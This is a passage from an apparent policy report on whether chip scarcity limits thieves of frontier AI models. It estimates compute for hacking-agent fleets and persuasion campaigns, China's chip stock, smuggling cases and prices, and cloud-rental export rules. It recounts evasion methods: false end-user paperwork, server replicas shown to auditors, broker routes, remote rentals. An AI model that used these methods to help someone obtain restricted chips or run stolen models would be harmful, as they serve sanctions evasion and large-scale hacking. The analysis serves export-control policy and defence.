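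Persuasion takes more chips because the model has to hold a conversation. If it talked to each of the 100 million people for ten minutes a day, it would have about 700,000 conversations going at any moment, and more in the evening. At one to five sessions per GB300, that is 130,000 to 700,000 chips. The number needed is probably lower, since a chat is much shorter than the coding sessions behind these figures. The persuasion experiments that Puri cites suggest that a small model may be good enough here too.

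An authoritarian government could want either of these at home, and another state might want to influence an election abroad. Both uses need many chips, but a stolen model adds less to them than it does to research.

### A large force of hacking agents

If a frontier agent needs a full day to look for a way into one organization, a hacking campaign against 10,000 organizations takes 10,000 agent-days. Running 10,000 agents would finish the work in a day and require 1,900 to 10,000 GB300s. Running 100 agents would require 19 to 100 GB300s and take more than three months.

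The larger fleet finds the same ways in, but it finds them before the defenders can react. Once the first victims report an attack, other organizations start to fix the flaw and watch for the same methods, so a slow campaign loses targets. A military that wants to disable many systems when a war begins would pay a lot for speed. A ransomware gang can work through a list slowly, as gangs already do, and would probably accept losing some of the targets.

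This is also the aim that might lead someone other than a government to assemble a fleet. The chips for 1,000 frontier agents would cost $8 million to $40 million. The richest gangs could afford the low end but seem unlikely to pay the high end.

### Selling the output

A thief selling access to a stolen model needs many customers, and economies of scale favor the developer who already has them. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money this way. Li and Bye's figures suggest that the margin is less of a problem than he implies. They calculate that if the output of a fifth of the projected 33 million GB300s were sold at current prices, the revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. That is about $400,000 to $800,000 a year for each of the 6.6 million chips, ten to twenty times what a chip costs.

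A thief with inefficient servers could still make a profit at those prices if buyers kept the chips in use. But few companies would send their data to an unknown seller of a stolen model when they can buy from the developer, and Li and Bye themselves warn that supply may exceed demand. The plan makes more sense for a state whose own companies can't buy American models, because it could supply a protected market where the main limit would be its number of chips.

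### What China has

China is the hardest case for the claim that chip scarcity stops rogue actors, because it has large data centers and its own chipmakers. Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China roughly 15%. China's share would be about three million H100-equivalents.

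An H200 does the same arithmetic as an H100, so dividing H100-equivalents by eight gives a rough number of GB300s for running agents.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | GB300s that could do the same work | Frontier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The H200s that several Chinese internet companies each obtained | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 to 6,500 |
| Huawei's Horinger data center, August 2026 | 81,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 53,000 |
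| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 to 390,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, median estimate | 660,000 | 83,000 | 83,000 to 430,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 to 570,000 |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 3 million | 375,000 | 375,000 to 2 million |

Some rows overlap, because the last one should include chips from several of the others. The conversion understates the performance of any smuggled Blackwell chips and probably overstates that of Huawei's chips, which have slower memory and worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

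The table omits rented chips because nobody has a good figure for them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if cloud companies know how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, they don't publish it and apparently don't give it to the US government either.

By this estimate, 100,000 frontier agents would take between 5% and 27% of the chips China had at the end of 2025. A million would take at least half and possibly more than all of them. Chinese companies already use these chips to serve customers and train models. Dean guessed that only about a fifth of the computing power China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced AI. A determined enough government could order companies to hand over some of their chips, though this would hurt its own AI industry.

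China could probably run a stolen model for surveillance or hacking at a scale that would do great damage. It would still be far behind in a research race, where the company it stole from might have several times as many agents and many more chips for experiments.

### Huawei and the Horinger data center

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, so its output shows how much computing power the country can add without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's total output would provide less than 4% as much computing power, or 880,000 H100-equivalents compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

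High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory because there isn't enough of the fast kind. The 950PR reads 1.6 TB a second from memory, a fifth as much as Nvidia's B300. Another 430,000 chips depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from South Korea's Samsung and others, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

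The data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the clearest example of a large number of Ascend chips at one site. Epoch AI's analysts measured its cooling towers in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electricity use and then its number of chips. They checked the result against the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

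Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the site's first working building to June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026, three buildings were running with 81,000, and a fourth was due to raise the total to 104,000 around the end of the year. Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has enough electricity for much more, so Xataka concludes that a lack of chips is holding it back.

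China could close some of the gap by buying foreign chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The 600,000 in Hong Kong are a fifth of that.

### Evidence that the shortage binds

The most direct evidence comes from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. It trains its models on rented computing power, mostly from overseas providers, and usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. Chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship,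 Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

The forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 requires licences but doesn't ban rentals outright, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. American companies are also slowing Moonshot by getting better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the distillation measures to have an effect first and the limits on rented chips to hurt the large training runs behind new flagships.

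The Moonshot report is about training, which a thief can skip. It is good evidence that GPU scarcity would hold back a thief who wanted to do AI research, which involves training, but weak evidence about one who only wanted to run hacking agents.

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours because its GPUs were overloaded, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Customers who wanted large servers with Chinese chips faced waits of up to six months. A year earlier, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slowdowns and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies, and Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was very slow. Moonshot had excellent weights and willing customers but not enough chips to serve them, which is much the same position a thief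 would be in when trying to sell access to a stolen model.

Huawei can't yet supply enough AI chips to fill the gap. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it couldn't meet demand even inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### Evidence that it does not

Despite the shortage, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3, one of the strongest models of its time, by combining chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwells. A White House official has accused Moonshot of also using GB300s in Thailand.

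DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the site would be about as large as Horinger was in August and could run tens of thousands of frontier agents. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's plan would take about half of that year's output or more.

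Developers can also get by with smaller models. Z.AI, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.4 in late November. It has 750 billion weights, and Z.AI says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, a Chinese lab could run several times as many agents on the same chips without stealing a model.

A state could also have enough chips to run a stolen model even when companies can't serve all their paying customers. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers because it is a startup that competes with everyone else for chips. An intelligence agency wouldn't have to serve millions of people, and it could take chips from companies that do.

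A shortage of chips may even make theft more attractive, because a country gains more from a stolen model when its own models are further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that China's lag behind American models could grow from between three and six months to about nine months.

### How a 2025 forecast has fared

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, close to the 20 million that companies had sold by then. He also expected the stock to grow 2.25 times a year, to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. That growth rate was too low. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Adding only Nvidia's estimated 2026 output would bring the total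 to 43 million, without counting that year's chips from Google or other companies.

His figures for China are harder to judge. He expected China to keep about 12% of the world's computing power, with its own chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI later estimated a share of roughly 15% and a lag of three to four years. But to keep 12% in 2026, China would have to add at least 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Huawei will make. Unless imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers supply the rest, its share is probably falling. In a discussion of Huawei's large CloudMatrix system, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a critic complained that the forecast had practically ignored Chinese chip production. Judging by Huawei's output since then, that doesn't look like a serious mistake.

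Dean also thought China would merge its computing power into a single national AI effort by the end of 2027. There was little sign of this when Moonshot had to piece together chips from separate cloud companies. If it happened, the comparison with China's total stock would be much more realistic, because a thief inside that effort could use the whole stock.

He projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent agents on 6% of its chips, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Six percent would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 125,000 GB300s for running agents. At today's rate of one to five frontier agents per GB300, those chips could run 125,000 to 650,000 agents, each at perhaps a thirtieth of the speed he projects. He was counting on much more efficient models and on inference-only chips. If he is right, a thief who stole such a model would also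 benefit from its efficiency, and a stock of chips the size of China's could run a very large fleet of agents.

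## Buying restricted chips on the black market

Smugglers supplied part of China's stock of accelerators by buying restricted chips elsewhere and bringing them in without a US licence. Their trade is the best evidence of what a model thief who can't buy chips lawfully would face, because its prices, customers and risks are documented. The sample is unusual, though, because nearly all of the evidence concerns large orders for China.

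### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so researchers work from what journalists, customs offices and prosecutors happen to see. The early estimates now look far too low. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, expected smugglers to bring only hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. It gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Two years later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) put the 2024 figure at about 140,000, eleven times the CNAS number, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

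Grunewald and Fist reached their estimate by extrapolating from reported cases. Part of their model multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted hardware, 57 for whole servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those offering cards had about 400. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of 98,400 chips. Some of the listings are probably fake, so they treat the search mainly as a sign that the market exists.

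The median estimate cited earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. For exports, it listed a dozen cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For sales in China, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as Grunewald and Fist had, and got a median of 700,000.

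The weakest number in this estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. The list of cases is also dominated by two, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up almost 90% of it.

Epoch AI has also looked for smuggling in trade records, a method that requires no guesses about vendors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of about $3.2 billion, because a smuggler who hides the destination from Malaysian customs may still declare the goods on arrival in China. At $35,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 91,000 H100s, a plausible number for one route over fifteen months. Stewart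 says the gap doesn't prove diversion. The servers' recorded prices, $80,000 to $150,000 each, are also well below the price of a machine with eight H100s, so many may have held fewer or older chips, or the importers may have understated their value.

The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because two of them draw on the third. Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor from Grunewald and Fist, and a ChinaTalk analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the vendors, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. But the estimates would have to be far too high for the error to matter to a thief who needs a few dozen chips.

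### The cases

US prosecutors have brought most of the known cases. Apart from what defendants have admitted in guilty pleas, the middle column contains only allegations.

| Case | Allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun, all linked to the server maker Super Micro | Diverted servers to China through a company that bought $2.5 billion of them | Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large |
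| Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Tried to order over a thousand servers for China by way of Thailand | Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | Illegally exported B300 servers, of which 74 out of 130 entered China | Prosecutors in Keelung charged them in August 2026 |
| Greg Lui, California | Smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China | The FBI arrested him on October 1, 2026, on three counts |
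| Megaspeed, Singapore | Possible export violations | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |

The evidence is strongest in Hsu's case because he pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney in Houston called it the first conviction for diverting AI hardware and said that officers had stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as probably having reached China.

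The Super Micro case is far larger. One defendant, Liaw, co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board. Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Sun, a broker, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

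The Taiwanese defendants include one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) gives the figure of 74 servers. Eight B300s can just hold Kimi K3, so each of those servers could run a copy of a model that size, even though 74 looks like a small number next to $510 million.

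Megaspeed is the hardest case to interpret. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg count quoted by Epoch AI, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a request for Nvidia's sales records followed in May 2025 and an inspection with Singaporean officers that June, after which the Justice Department took the lead.

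Prosecutors describe much the same pattern in most of these cases. The paperwork names a company outside China as the final user, the goods go there or to a warehouse on the way, and somebody then sends them on to China under a false description. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors also say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count after the real servers had gone.

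### What a smuggled chip costs

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, prosecutors cite an order Lui placed with an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. That is about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. The chip price is close to the H100's release price, so Lui was paying roughly what any buyer would. At that price, his alleged $300 million trade would have covered about 1,070 servers.

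His customers in China presumably paid more. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The markups on the orders below are somewhat lower. Most of these orders come from news investigations that Epoch AI or Grunewald and Fist collected.

| Order | Chips | Total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lui's purchase from the manufacturer | 216 H100s | $7.6 million | $35,000 |
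| A Chinese appliance company, through a Malaysian broker | 2,400 H100s | $120 million | $50,000 |
| A second broker's order | About 2,000 | $103 million | $51,500 |
| A third broker's sales | 4,800 H100s | $230 million | $48,000 |
| Sales across China, April to July 2025 | About 24,000, over half of them B200s | $1 billion | $42,000 |
| Chinese universities and institutes, 2025–26 | 56 of various restricted types | $1.7 million | $30,000 |

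The three broker orders suggest a premium of about 40% over Lui's price. Grunewald and Fist thought that smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, perhaps because American buyers were also paying more than the release price during the shortage. They found that delivery took weeks rather than months.

A buyer inside China who wanted 32 H100s, enough for Hyperstack's Kimi K3 machine, would pay about $1.6 million instead of $1.1 million. A lone person couldn't pay either price. For a gang that could pay $1.1 million, the export rules add a few hundred thousand dollars to the price and some risk of getting cheated.

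Criminal incomes are large enough to cover this many times over. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs about $814 million in 2024, and that the Conti gang alone took at least $180 million in 2021. One victim paid the Dark Angels gang $75 million in 2024, enough to buy 1,500 H100s at $50,000 each. By the conversion used earlier for China's stock, those chips could run between 190 and just under 1,000 agents of a frontier model, which is close to the threshold for operating at scale. But a gang would have to divide the money among its members and launder it, and would also need a building with enough power.

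North Korea has more money than any gang. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At black-market prices, that money would buy 30,000 H100s, more than a fifth of the chips that Grunewald and Fist think entered China in 2024. But the government has other uses for the money, notably weapons, and 30,000 H100s draw about 21 megawatts before cooling, a lot for a country short of electricity. It could buy and run a few hundred chips without straining its budget or its grid.

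### Who buys

Almost every identified buyer is a Chinese company or state body. The FBI alleges in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names Alibaba as the reported destination of the Super Micro servers, but Alibaba denies this. The universities in the table come from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. Most of these universities have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

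Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report of one large Russian case, in which an Indian pharmaceutical company passed nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia within six months. If those were H100s, they would fill about 280 machines of the size Hyperstack used. Most of the smuggled chips that turn up in Russia are different. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes cheap microcontrollers and similar parts for missiles and drones, which can't run a language model.

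None of the cases involves accelerators for Iran, North Korea, a ransomware gang or a terrorist group. Hsu's chips went to China, Hong Kong and "other destinations" that prosecutors did not name.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI and CNAS set out to count smuggling into China, so they would not have listed a sale to a gang in Moscow. Enforcement also focuses on China. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that the top priority is "anything with a China nexus". A gang in Germany that buys H100s from a German dealer breaks no export rule, so the purchase could not lead to a smuggling case. There may also be few criminals who want accelerators yet, since a commercial account or a small open model serves most of them well enough. Public records can't distinguish between these explanations.

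### A buyer who wants four servers

A small order attracts less attention at nearly every stage. The appliance company's $120 million purchase was so big that it triggered a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but an order for four servers probably would not trigger one.

The known cases suggest that many small purchases go undetected. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six older A100 chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with sixty, which together make up 66 of the list's 157,000 chips. But the newspapers it draws on found dozens of vendors, many of whom said they sold a few dozen chips a month. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, about the price of one H100 server. C4ADS found the university purchases only because the buyers left government records, which a private group doesn't leave.

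Finding a willing seller may be harder than avoiding the police. The vendors are mostly in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, and they sell to local repeat customers. A buyer in another country would have to run the machines in China or ship them out, which makes little sense for anyone who could order from a dealer at home. Grunewald and Fist warn that some online listings are fake or for counterfeit goods, and a criminal who is cheated can't sue.

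Brokers also have more to gain from large customers. At a margin of $15,000 a chip, a broker would gross $480,000 on 32 chips and $36 million on the appliance company's order. Small vendors exist, and many would welcome $480,000, but a vendor who suspected that the customer was a terrorist group would have good reason to refuse. Violating US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, whereas supplying a terrorist group that goes on to kill people can bring a life sentence. The Chinese police tolerate the chip trade but would be very unlikely to tolerate supplying such a group.

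So the current black market does not suit most small thieves. It is useful to a buyer who is already in China, or who lives under an embargo and has contacts in China.

### How well enforcement works

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Business Today reports that the departments also claimed an 18-fold rise in penalties for export violations compared with the Biden years. The rise is weak evidence about AI chips, because $252 million of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that Gerut counted over the year to May 2026 came from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, and another $95 million came from Cadence over chip-design software.

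Enforcement has stopped some shipments. The best example is the group around Zheng, which tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, according to Gerut. The seller's compliance checks blocked the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that this proved its due diligence works. The checks worked in that case, but in the Super Micro case the people accused of deceiving the compliance team included a company director, and the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at a site where, prosecutors allege, they were looking at replicas.

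BIS had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024. The broker's gross margin on the appliance company's order alone would equal two thirds of that budget. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress has since approved another $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. These increases are substantial, but new investigators take time to show results, and Rybicki expects cases now under investigation to take several years to reach an indictment.

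More than two years after Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed, nobody has announced a charge. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell complained in November that the department had put off restricting the company despite repeated warnings. A prosecution years later may deter brokers, who hope to stay in business, but it won't stop a group that needs chips for only one month to run a stolen model, unless fear of prosecution keeps the broker from selling to them.

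The November 2026 licence rule closes the gap that Lui allegedly used, since sellers did not then need a licence to ship to Malaysia or Singapore. Smugglers may move to other countries, as they seem to have done before, but they lose contacts and time with each move.

### Tracking chips by location

Most proposals to improve enforcement would require the chip or its owner to show where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require this for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported that lawmakers had agreed to attach the act to the same pending defense bill as the measure against Blackwell sales.

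Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", and it could choose among several. One is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Another is a location check by ping, in which a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply:

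*greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it must be within 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow, so an honest owner needs a checking computer reasonably close by to confirm the chip's location.

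The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the statement.

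Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the bill calls the audits periodic, not random or unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. The replicas in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant for such a visit. A ping would be much harder to fake with an empty server case, so the law might change little if Commerce chooses audits because they are easier for industry.

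Location checks would help most against the large trade with China. They would do little to stop a thief elsewhere, because the bill covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and the checks are for whether those chips have gone to a "destination of concern". An H100 in Hamburg would pass no matter who was using it, and one that stayed in Ohio would not be checked.

Rules about ownership would address the problem more directly. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require a notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip or transfers it to a new owner. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that only certified distributors make the initial sale and that approved carriers tag each shipment. Under the first proposal, a German dealer who sold four used servers to an unknown company might have to give the US government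 the buyer's name. The buyer could still be a front, but investigators would have a lead they don't have now.

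## Renting computing power under cover

A thief who rents accelerators doesn't need to smuggle chips or find a building with enough power to run them. The customer logs in over the internet, copies the model's files to the provider's servers and pays by the hour, while the chips stay where their owner lawfully installed them. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the problem this creates for export law. A customer in a restricted country rents the computing power of an advanced American chip that never leaves an overseas data center, so controls on shipping chips have no effect. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cloud access is now "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the chip rules shut out.

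### How renting stayed legal

In an advisory opinion to a company that had asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity is not subject to US export rules, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The opinion left in place two limits that matter for a thief. An American provider needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Sanctions law may also forbid it to serve particular people or countries. A provider that knowingly rented servers to a group planning a biological attack would break the rules even if the group used very few chips. But the weapons rule applies only if the provider knows its service will help, or is at least aware of a high probability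 that it will, and the company that asked for the opinion had told BIS that it had "no visibility" of the programs its customers ran.

In a 2014 opinion, BIS extended this reasoning to software that people use online without downloading. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits that opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer as a potential export. The chip controls that began in 2022 barred sellers from shipping advanced accelerators to China but generally didn't stop people there from using the same accelerators remotely.

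Chinese companies took advantage of this early. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips. Their economies alone would not explain imports on that scale.

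In May 2025, BIS qualified its old position. It warned that some activities might need a licence if they gave companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to advanced chips for training AI models, because the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (BIS, 2025). A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* gives the example of an exporter who knows that a rental company will use the chips to train models for a Chinese customer. The warning was about training, though, which someone with a stolen model doesn't need to do.

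Nobody has counted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a model to estimate that they supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures are rough, and in April ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

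### The rule of November 19, 2026

The interim final rule that set the current country list also dealt with rentals. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations works through the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data center, depending on who will use them remotely. The requirement applies when all of the following are true:

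1. The hardware is an advanced accelerator or a server that contains one. Related software and technology count too, but high-bandwidth memory sold separately does not.
2. It is going to a data center in any country outside the United States.
3. The data center provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies that have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does.
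4. The computing power available to those companies adds up to more than 12 million TPP.
5. The supplier knows this or has reason to know it.

BIS decides applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year, according to ChinaTalk. TechCrunch counts 22 members in the embargoed group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure.

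The words "to or for" extend the rule to middlemen. Holland & Knight explain that a supplier may need a licence if a data center's customer is, for example, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one or supplies it with models. Restricted companies also can't stay under the limit by spreading their use over several sites that work as one, because BIS treats these as "linked data centers" and adds up their computing power. Use by all restricted customers at a data center counts towards the same 12 million.

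Suppliers must ask a foreign data center about its know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to answer, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls a refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, a data center that won't answer will have trouble buying more chips.

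The rule also covers chips already in place. If an operator takes on restricted customers and passes the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the hardware, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn their buyers of this. American cloud companies are exempt from the country rule for Malaysia, but they would need a licence to rent a thousand H100s there to a Chinese company.

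Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or BIS may restrict their future chip purchases.

Under one large remaining exemption, a supplier needs no licence if the restricted companies use the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and video apps do. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. ChinaTalk raises concerns about how BIS will check compliance. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. That company could use the same chips to recommend videos or to run a chatbot.

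### The dispute over legal authority

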